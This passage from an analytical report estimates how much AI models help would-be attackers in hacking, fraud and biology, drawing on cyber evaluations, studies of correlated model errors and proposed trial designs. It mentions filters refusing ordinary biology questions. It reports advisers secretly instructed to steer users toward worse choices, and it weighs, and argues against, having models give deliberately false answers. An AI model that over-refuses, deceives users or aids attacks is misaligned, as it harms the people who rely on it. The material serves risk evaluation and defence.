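Extra attempts can also raise the risk of discovery or injury. If each attempt at a step carried a 1% chance of either, the total risk for the ten-step task would be about 10% with step-by-step tests and 25% without them.

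These figures assume that each attempt is a fresh chance to get the step right, as it is when a cook's mistake is a slip of the hand. If the recipe itself is wrong, the cook will repeat the mistake every time. With a 10% chance of a mistake in each of ten written steps, 35% of people would have a correct recipe and succeed on the first try, while the other 65% would never succeed by following theirs.

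Those 65% would have to find the mistake. If they could test each step, they would see where it was and could ask for a different answer. If they could check only the end result, they would know only that something had gone wrong. If exactly one step was wrong, they could replace the steps one at a time, which would take an average of 5.5 more runs, or 55 step-attempts, even if every replacement was right. In 26% of recipes, two or more steps would be wrong, and replacing one step at a time with the rest unchanged would never work.

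### How kinds of misuse compare

The table shows roughly what feedback a person gets in three areas of misuse, but tasks within each area can vary a good deal.

| | Computer intrusion | Fraud and persuasion | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often seconds | Hours to weeks | Days to months |
| Price | Mostly computing time | Low for each message | Materials, equipment and labour |
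| Clarity | High for whether a program runs | Low for a single response, better for thousands | Often low |
| Exposure | Low in private, higher on someone else's network | Any recipient can report a message | Purchases can attract notice, and accidents can injure |

### Computer intrusion

A program usually runs or fails within seconds. An AI agent, a model that can use software tools to carry out a task, can read the error message, change the program and run it again. The user doesn't have to judge the failed versions.

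*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, is AISI's hardest so far, and its designers had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

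An agent that made mistakes at the rate in the ten-step example and never corrected them would have about a three-in-a-million chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have made far fewer mistakes or corrected most of those it made. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and never succeeded, so quick feedback was not enough by itself.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No person took part, so the results show that a model can do its own checking in this area, but not how well a novice would do with its help.

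Real attackers already use similar tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described them in a November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. As Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that the tools search more exhaustively than people working without them, learn from their failures immediately, and cost little to run. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, and ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen.

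AI answers can be harder for cyber defenders to check than for attackers. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that attackers get a clear signal of success, such as malicious software contacting its owner, while defenders often have no similar signal that a measure worked. An attack may simply fail, but a mistaken defensive change can shut down the system it was meant to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that people must therefore weigh each defensive action, so defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

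### Fraud and persuasion

People who send messages can easily count the replies, but the count is noisy. Suppose a charity wants to know which of two fundraising letters works better. If 1% of people respond to the first and 2% to the second, the charity needs to send about 2,300 copies of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 copies of each, it would expect one reply to the first and two to the second, and chance could easily reverse that order.

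Persuasion is harder to measure than fraud, because a change of mind isn't a definite event like a payment. People who share a political message may have agreed with it already. To find out whether it changed anyone's opinion, the sender would need to survey people who had seen it and similar people who hadn't.

Bad advice sets a user back less when the task is writing persuasive messages, for two reasons. First, an ordinary user is much like the people who will receive the messages, so they can read one and form some opinion of whether it is convincing, which they can't do with a list of laboratory materials. Second, the messages don't depend on one another as the steps of a recipe do, so if one in ten is badly written, the other nine can still work. But any recipient may report a message, and a test on thousands of people gives all of them that chance.

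### Biology and chemistry

Feedback from laboratory work is slow and expensive, and a mistake at one step may not show until several steps later. This is closer to the version of the ten-step example where only the end result is visible. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but eight weeks was still too short for most of them to complete the core series.

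A failure is also hard to interpret, because the advice may have been right and the person may have carried it out badly. Suppose a novice receives an instruction that has a 10% chance of being wrong. Wrong instructions always fail, and the novice botches right ones half the time. The chance that the instruction is wrong rises slowly with each failed attempt:

| Failures in a row | Chance that the instruction is wrong |
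|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |

A novice who gives up on the instruction after one failure will usually be rejecting good advice. The instruction is more likely to be wrong than right only after four failures, and by then the novice may have spent weeks on a single step. A computer carries out a program exactly as written, so a failed program is much better evidence of a fault in the program or its settings than a failed laboratory step is of a fault in the instruction. Practice in the laboratory would help the novice by making success more likely and each failure more informative.

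When work in biology or chemistry is done on a computer, software can quickly catch an error in a calculation, but it can't confirm that a real substance or organism will behave as predicted.

Checking an answer can also put the user at risk. Suppliers can notice orders for unusual materials, and a person without training can be injured by what they are testing. Fully testing a plan to cause harm would also come close to committing the crime.

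### Asking several models

When a test is too slow or dangerous, a user can ask a second model whether it agrees with the first. This takes a minute and costs almost nothing, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each of two models accepts a false claim as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are unrelated, and rises as the same claims increasingly fool both models. Then:

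chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In their example, one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were unrelated, the two models would accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time, so disagreement would expose 90% of the stronger model's errors. If the weaker model shared all of the stronger one's errors, they would both accept the same 5% of false claims, and disagreement would expose none of the stronger model's errors.

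Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models that anyone can download and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between errors in their written answers. With that correlation, both models in the example would accept the same 2.1% of false claims, and a check by the weaker model would have a 57% chance of revealing an error made by the stronger one. A user who assumed that the models' errors were unrelated would therefore greatly overestimate the value of a second opinion.

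Agreement between two models would still be some evidence that their answer is right. Suppose each model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1.2% if their errors are unrelated and 3.8% if the correlation is 0.25, compared with 10% for one model alone. But in the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

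Models also tend to give the same wrong answer, so the user misses the warning that a disagreement would have provided. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong in a large test set, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The share was slightly higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. If accuracy and overlap continue to rise together, newer models will make fewer mistakes, but checking with a second model will expose a smaller share of them.

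The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because weaker models counted equally. A user who knew which model was best would have got more correct answers by asking only that model.

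Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some confident errors, though it compared them on only 46 difficult science questions.

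A user can also look for contradictions without knowing the subject. For example, they can ask separately whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, though the contradiction doesn't show which. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to find.

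AI is quickly getting better at checking some kinds of work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models detect errors in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and by July 2026 the best model found 99% in papers with a single error. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The 99% figure doesn't account for false alarms, which were measured with an earlier model. Many errors in a paper conflict with something else in it, such as a table that doesn't match the text, whereas a laboratory instruction can be internally consistent and still fail.

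Testing an answer directly has an advantage over asking another model to check it, even a more capable one. Two models may repeat the same mistake because they learned it from the same texts, but those texts don't affect whether a program runs or a key turns.

### Looking up sources and asking experts

Users can catch a mistake that several models share by checking a source, unless the models learned the mistake from that source. They still have to find the relevant passage and understand it. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues accepted about a fifth of the false answers even with source passages in front of them. Published instructions for difficult work often leave out what the intended reader already knows, so a novice can confirm every sentence of a model's answer and still not notice that a step is missing.

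An expert can notice the missing step without running an experiment, so expert advice is especially valuable when tests take weeks. A student or a homeowner mainly needs some of the expert's time. Someone who plans to cause harm also risks being reported if the expert guesses the purpose. If they hide the purpose by leaving out details, the expert's advice may not fit what they intend to do, much as a chatbot's diagnosis can be wrong when a patient leaves out a symptom. Looking up sources and asking a commercial chatbot can also leave records, although people can run some models on their own computers.

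### When a cheap test misleads

A quick test can give a user false confidence because it detects only the kind of failure it measures. For example, a backup program can run every night without an error message but save only empty files, which the user may not notice until the originals are lost.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 10 don't run, 20 run but have a hidden flaw, and 70 work as intended. A user who runs them all will discard the 10 that fail and keep 90, of which 20 (22%) are flawed. This raises the share of working programs from 70% to 78%, but a user who assumes that any program that runs also works will rely on all 20 flawed ones.

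For computer intrusion, one such hidden flaw is that the program reveals its user to the defenders. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* lists avoiding detection among the technical problems an attacker has to solve, but attackers get poor feedback on whether they have solved it. If nothing happens after an intrusion, the defenders may have missed it, or they may be watching to learn more.

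Test results suggest that models are much weaker at evasion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both on individual tasks that involved attacking networks and on those that involved finding and exploiting weaknesses. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85%. On evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. We would expect this pattern if models improve fastest where success is easy to see, although the evasion tasks may simply have been harder.

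The Zero Energy result doesn't address this weakness, because there were no defenders to react. Alexander Martin reports that the NCSC finds AI tools noisy, and therefore easy to detect, in real attacks. An attacker who loses nothing when an attempt fails may not care, and can move on to another target. But for an attacker who needs to stay hidden in a particular network, one detected attempt may end the operation, however little effort the attempts took. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect if their developers prioritise stealth.

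## Whether attackers without expertise would lose as much

Researchers can't run trials with real attackers, so they infer how attackers would use a model from studies of patients, physicians and paid volunteers. They reason that people using a model often score lower than the model alone, partly because they misjudge which of its answers to trust, and that untrained people who intend harm would make the same mistakes. If so, a model's test scores overstate what those people could do with it.

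The first step has good support. The second has some support, but users in the Oxford trial lost many points because they left out facts, and neither of the main biology trials counted errors in how far users trusted the AI. The third is the weakest. Attackers differ from volunteers in knowledge, motive, time and choice of task, and some of these differences would increase their losses while others would reduce them.

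The fourth step holds only for some of the attacker's errors. An attacker who accepts every answer should do about as well as the model alone, provided the test covered the kinds of mistakes the model makes in real work. The model's test scores overstate what an attacker can do with it when the attacker rejects right answers, asks poor questions or can't carry out the advice.

### Reasons to expect equal or larger losses

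Attackers without expertise know too little to spot a model's mistakes. *Bio hazards*, a press article, reports the view of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested something similar on 3,132 people, who could decline to answer difficult questions chosen because the AI would get them wrong. People with access to AI hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

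Over-reliance like this reduces uplift most when a model's mistakes are common, as they were in the laboratory trial. Sixty people who used models requested cloning materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks, they found that many had requested wrong materials as well, and that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. About half had therefore failed before their practical skill could make a difference. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did.

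Long tasks also magnify small doubts. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model is right on each 95% of the time, and a user who rejects a right answer always replaces it with a wrong one:

| Share of right answers the user rejects | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 6% |

A user who doubts one right answer in five would do badly at this task even with an excellent model. But the calculation allows only one attempt, and a user who can test each step will find many of the mistakes.

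Novices may also ask vague questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know which follow-up questions to ask, whereas benchmark questions come from experts who use the right technical terms. But the loss from vague questions may be shrinking, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 cope much better with poor prompts than models from mid-2025 did.

An attacker working alone can't safely show the model's answer to a colleague. The laboratory trial already includes this disadvantage, because Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and didn't let participants post on forums. The trial's results therefore need no further reduction for it when applied to attackers. The disadvantage also matters less for a group, whose members can check one another's work.

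### Reasons to expect smaller losses

People reject correct AI answers mostly because they already believe something else. Most adults have opinions about headaches, but few have any about which laboratory materials to order. The trivia teams adopted an AI's answer almost every time they had no confident answer of their own. If attackers do the same, they would override a model less often than medical trials suggest.

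People who know little about a subject don't always defer to the model, though. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues knew almost nothing about the questions, but still scored below the best model on several question sets. People can form opinions as they work, from a web page or the model's own earlier replies, and then reject a better answer because of them.

Deferring to a model also becomes more rewarding as models improve. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists an Anthropic trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, while people using the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. People therefore seem to get at least part of the benefit of a better model. The paper gives only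 descriptive statistics for this trial, so the difference could be due to chance.

Attackers may have months to work and strong reasons to succeed. Among people who attended nearly every session of the laboratory trial, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the one among all participants. However, the comparison of regular attenders is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because having a model may have influenced who kept attending.

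Jia and colleagues estimate that people can learn to recognise common laboratory failures in weeks or months, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. Months of practice could therefore help an attacker notice that something has gone wrong, but not work out which piece of advice caused it.

Motivation might make people more careful. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately. But the AI's advice was always wrong, so doubting it more could only help. With a model that is usually right, the same caution could lead a motivated person to reject more good advice.

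People who rely on AI may also become less persistent. In trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help gave up more often than those who had never had it. This is a weak objection to the argument from motivation, because an attacker would usually keep access to the model and care more about the result than a volunteer doing arithmetic.

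### How agents change the user's part

A chatbot user has to decide whether to believe each answer, while an agent user can set a goal and wait for the result, which gives them far fewer chances to reject a right answer. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of rejecting a right answer each time they review one. If they review 20 right answers, they will accept all of them only 36% of the time. If they review only the finished work, and it is right, they will accept it 95% of the time.

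Models can also correct users' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised the share of novices' responses that involved correcting a major error by 37 percentage points, although the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. Only 12% of participants rated error detection the most useful kind of help, so participants may not have noticed how much it helped.

The argument is strongest for work on computers, where an agent can run a program and see whether it works. Developers are beginning to test whether models can do something similar in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own first results. A simulation can show how much of the planning a model can take over, but a person or a robot still has to do the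 physical work.

Agents can also judge their own plans poorly. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but MCNAIR reports in a review of the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic still found weaknesses in strategic judgement and technical guidance. Handing the whole task to such a model keeps a user from overriding its correct answers, but also from noticing its mistakes.

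### Averages and the most capable users

Most trials report how much a model helps the average participant. That average is probably not the right number for estimating risk, because attackers are unlikely to be a random sample of the participants and the trials are unlikely to measure success itself.

Attackers who get far enough to be dangerous are probably more able or persistent than most volunteers. The laboratory trial suggests how much individuals can differ, because the same people apparently tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who managed both tasks had finished the core series. Nine people across both groups did, compared with about four expected if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other. Leaving out people who stopped attending, and so failed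 at everything, raises the expected number only to about five.

A small trial will usually miss the rarest, most capable users. A group of 77, the number who had access to models in that trial, has a 54% chance of including someone from the most capable 1% of the population, but only a 7% chance of including someone from the top 0.1%. Many trials are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists trials with 30, 10 and 8 participants. Zhang and colleagues chart the top half of their performers separately, which is more informative than an average but still describes fairly ordinary users.

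Average scores can also hide changes in the chance of complete success. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that biologists' plans for a virology task contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a reduction of about a third. But if failures occurred independently and at random, the chance of a plan with none would rise about tenfold, from roughly 1 in 700 to 1 in 70. Real failures probably cluster in the hardest steps, so the true chance could be much lower or higher. No participant produced a complete protocol. Evaluators should therefore report the best results and the spread as well as the mean.

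None of this shows that the most capable users make fewer errors of trust. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues compared participants by reasoning ability and by experience with biology and language models, and found no group that clearly benefited more from the models. They could test this only on cell culture, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

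### Novices or people with some training

Some biosecurity writers argue that helping people with partial expertise matters more than helping novices. A person with some training can ask precise questions, notice some bad advice and do the practical work, so a model only has to fill the gaps. Such people would also benefit from a new model earlier than novices would, so evaluators who wait for a trial in which complete novices succeed may miss the point at which trained people became dangerous. Past attackers fit this concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and the American anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior biodefence researcher.

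The main counterargument is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have about 300 novices with that aim and 0.2 biologists. The novices would pose the greater total risk unless a biologist was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That ratio is plausible for a task at which novices almost always fail, but it would fall quickly if AI helped novices more than biologists.

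Experts are better than novices at spotting wrong answers, but they also reject more right ones, so they may not get any closer to the model's own score. They have a clearer advantage in asking the model questions and carrying out its advice.

Testing experts is harder because they are difficult to recruit and differ widely in experience. METR recommends starting pilot studies now. One way to account for the differences in experience is to give each expert two similar harmless tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the results. Half of the experts should use the model first, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

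### Misleading answers as a deterrent

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals. A user who is refused knows that a safeguard has stopped them, and so may look elsewhere. A wrong answer could give them confidence in an approach that won't work. Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, repeats the suggestion in its summary of the study.

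The deterrent works only if the user over-relies on the AI by believing the false answer, acting on it and taking a long time to discover the mistake. Other experiments show that people can be misled this way. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Those advisers raised the odds that participants preferred the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

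Those participants chose between options such as fitness trackers and could not test the advice. Someone who receives a false computer program may find out in seconds by running it. The deterrent would therefore work best where tests are slow, as in biology. Zhang and colleagues did not test the deterrent directly, because no group in their study received deliberately misleading answers.

Much of the harm would fall on honest users. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, 100 of them intend harm, and a filter catches 99% of those 100 but also flags 1% of everyone else. The model would mislead 99 would-be attackers and 9,999 honest people, or about 101 honest people for each attacker. Filters do make such mistakes. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes models refusing ordinary questions on biosecurity grounds, including one about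 basic terminology. After a refusal, the researcher at least knows to look for the answer elsewhere. A false answer could waste weeks of work, or cause an accident if someone followed it in a laboratory.

If people knew that a model sometimes gave deliberately false answers about sensitive subjects, both honest users and attackers would have reason to doubt its true answers. That doubt could slow attackers down, as in the ten-step example. But the deterrent could also weaken the trust that the company relies on, and students, doctors and safety officers would reject more good advice.

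A refusal that doesn't explain how the filter works avoids these harms. Because misleading answers would also mislead many other people, they would be justified only if they delayed attackers much more than refusals do. No published trial appears to have measured the difference in delay.

### What an evaluator may conclude

The discount for errors of trust should differ between kinds of misuse:

| Kind of misuse | Reasonable assumption | Main uncertainty |
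|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Little loss where an agent can test its own work, so the agent's score alone is the best guide | Whether the attack stays hidden |
| Fraud and persuasion | Little loss on a single message, which an ordinary user can judge | Whether users can tell which campaign works |
| Biology and chemistry on paper or a computer | Some loss for novices, probably smaller with better models and agents | How much of the gap comes from trust rather than poor questions |
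| Laboratory work | Some loss is likely, but no one has measured how much | The model's own errors, practical skill and the most capable users |

An evaluator should not subtract a percentage found in a medical trial from a model's biology score. An increase in uplift also doesn't imply an equal increase in risk. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

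### Trial arms that would measure the loss

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that every trial name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. To measure errors of trust, researchers could use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one in length and difficulty, and randomly assign people to four groups. The success rates here are invented:

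| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Model, used as each person likes | 30% |
| Model, with a rule to follow every answer (full deference) | 40% |
| Model, with an expert who corrects wrong answers | 55% |

In this example, uplift is 20 points. People lose 10 points by using their own judgement instead of following every answer, and at least another 15 through model mistakes that an expert could have corrected. Participants in all three model groups write their own questions and do their own practical work, so poor questions and poor practical skills should affect the groups about equally. If following every answer instead led to worse results than ordinary use, people's judgement would be helping them.

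The expert should only correct the model's answers. An expert who also suggested better questions or demonstrated a technique would reduce other losses, and the comparison would no longer isolate the loss caused by wrong advice.

Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 40%. That is nearly five times the size of either group in the laboratory trial. Recording every decision could reduce the number needed.

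A fifth group could receive advice with planted errors, which would show how often people notice a mistake and how long they take to abandon it. The errors must be safe to act on, and they should be rare so that participants don't learn to distrust everything. Researchers should tell participants about them afterwards. Another group could receive refusals at the same points, which would test whether misleading answers delay people longer than refusals do. Researchers could then give both groups correct advice on a new task and see how much of it they still believed.

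Errors that researchers plant in a model's answers can't replace the errors the model makes itself. *LabCompiler* (2026), which describes an AI system that finds and repairs faults in laboratory protocols, reports that the system had a larger advantage over other models on naturally occurring errors than on ones the researchers introduced. People may also find one kind easier to catch than the other, so a trial should report results for the two separately.

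Researchers should recruit people with some training as well as novices, and offer some of them a substantial bonus for success. A bonus can't reproduce an attacker's motives, but comparing participants with and without one would show whether people who care more about the result follow a model's advice more or less often, and whether they are better at judging when to follow it.
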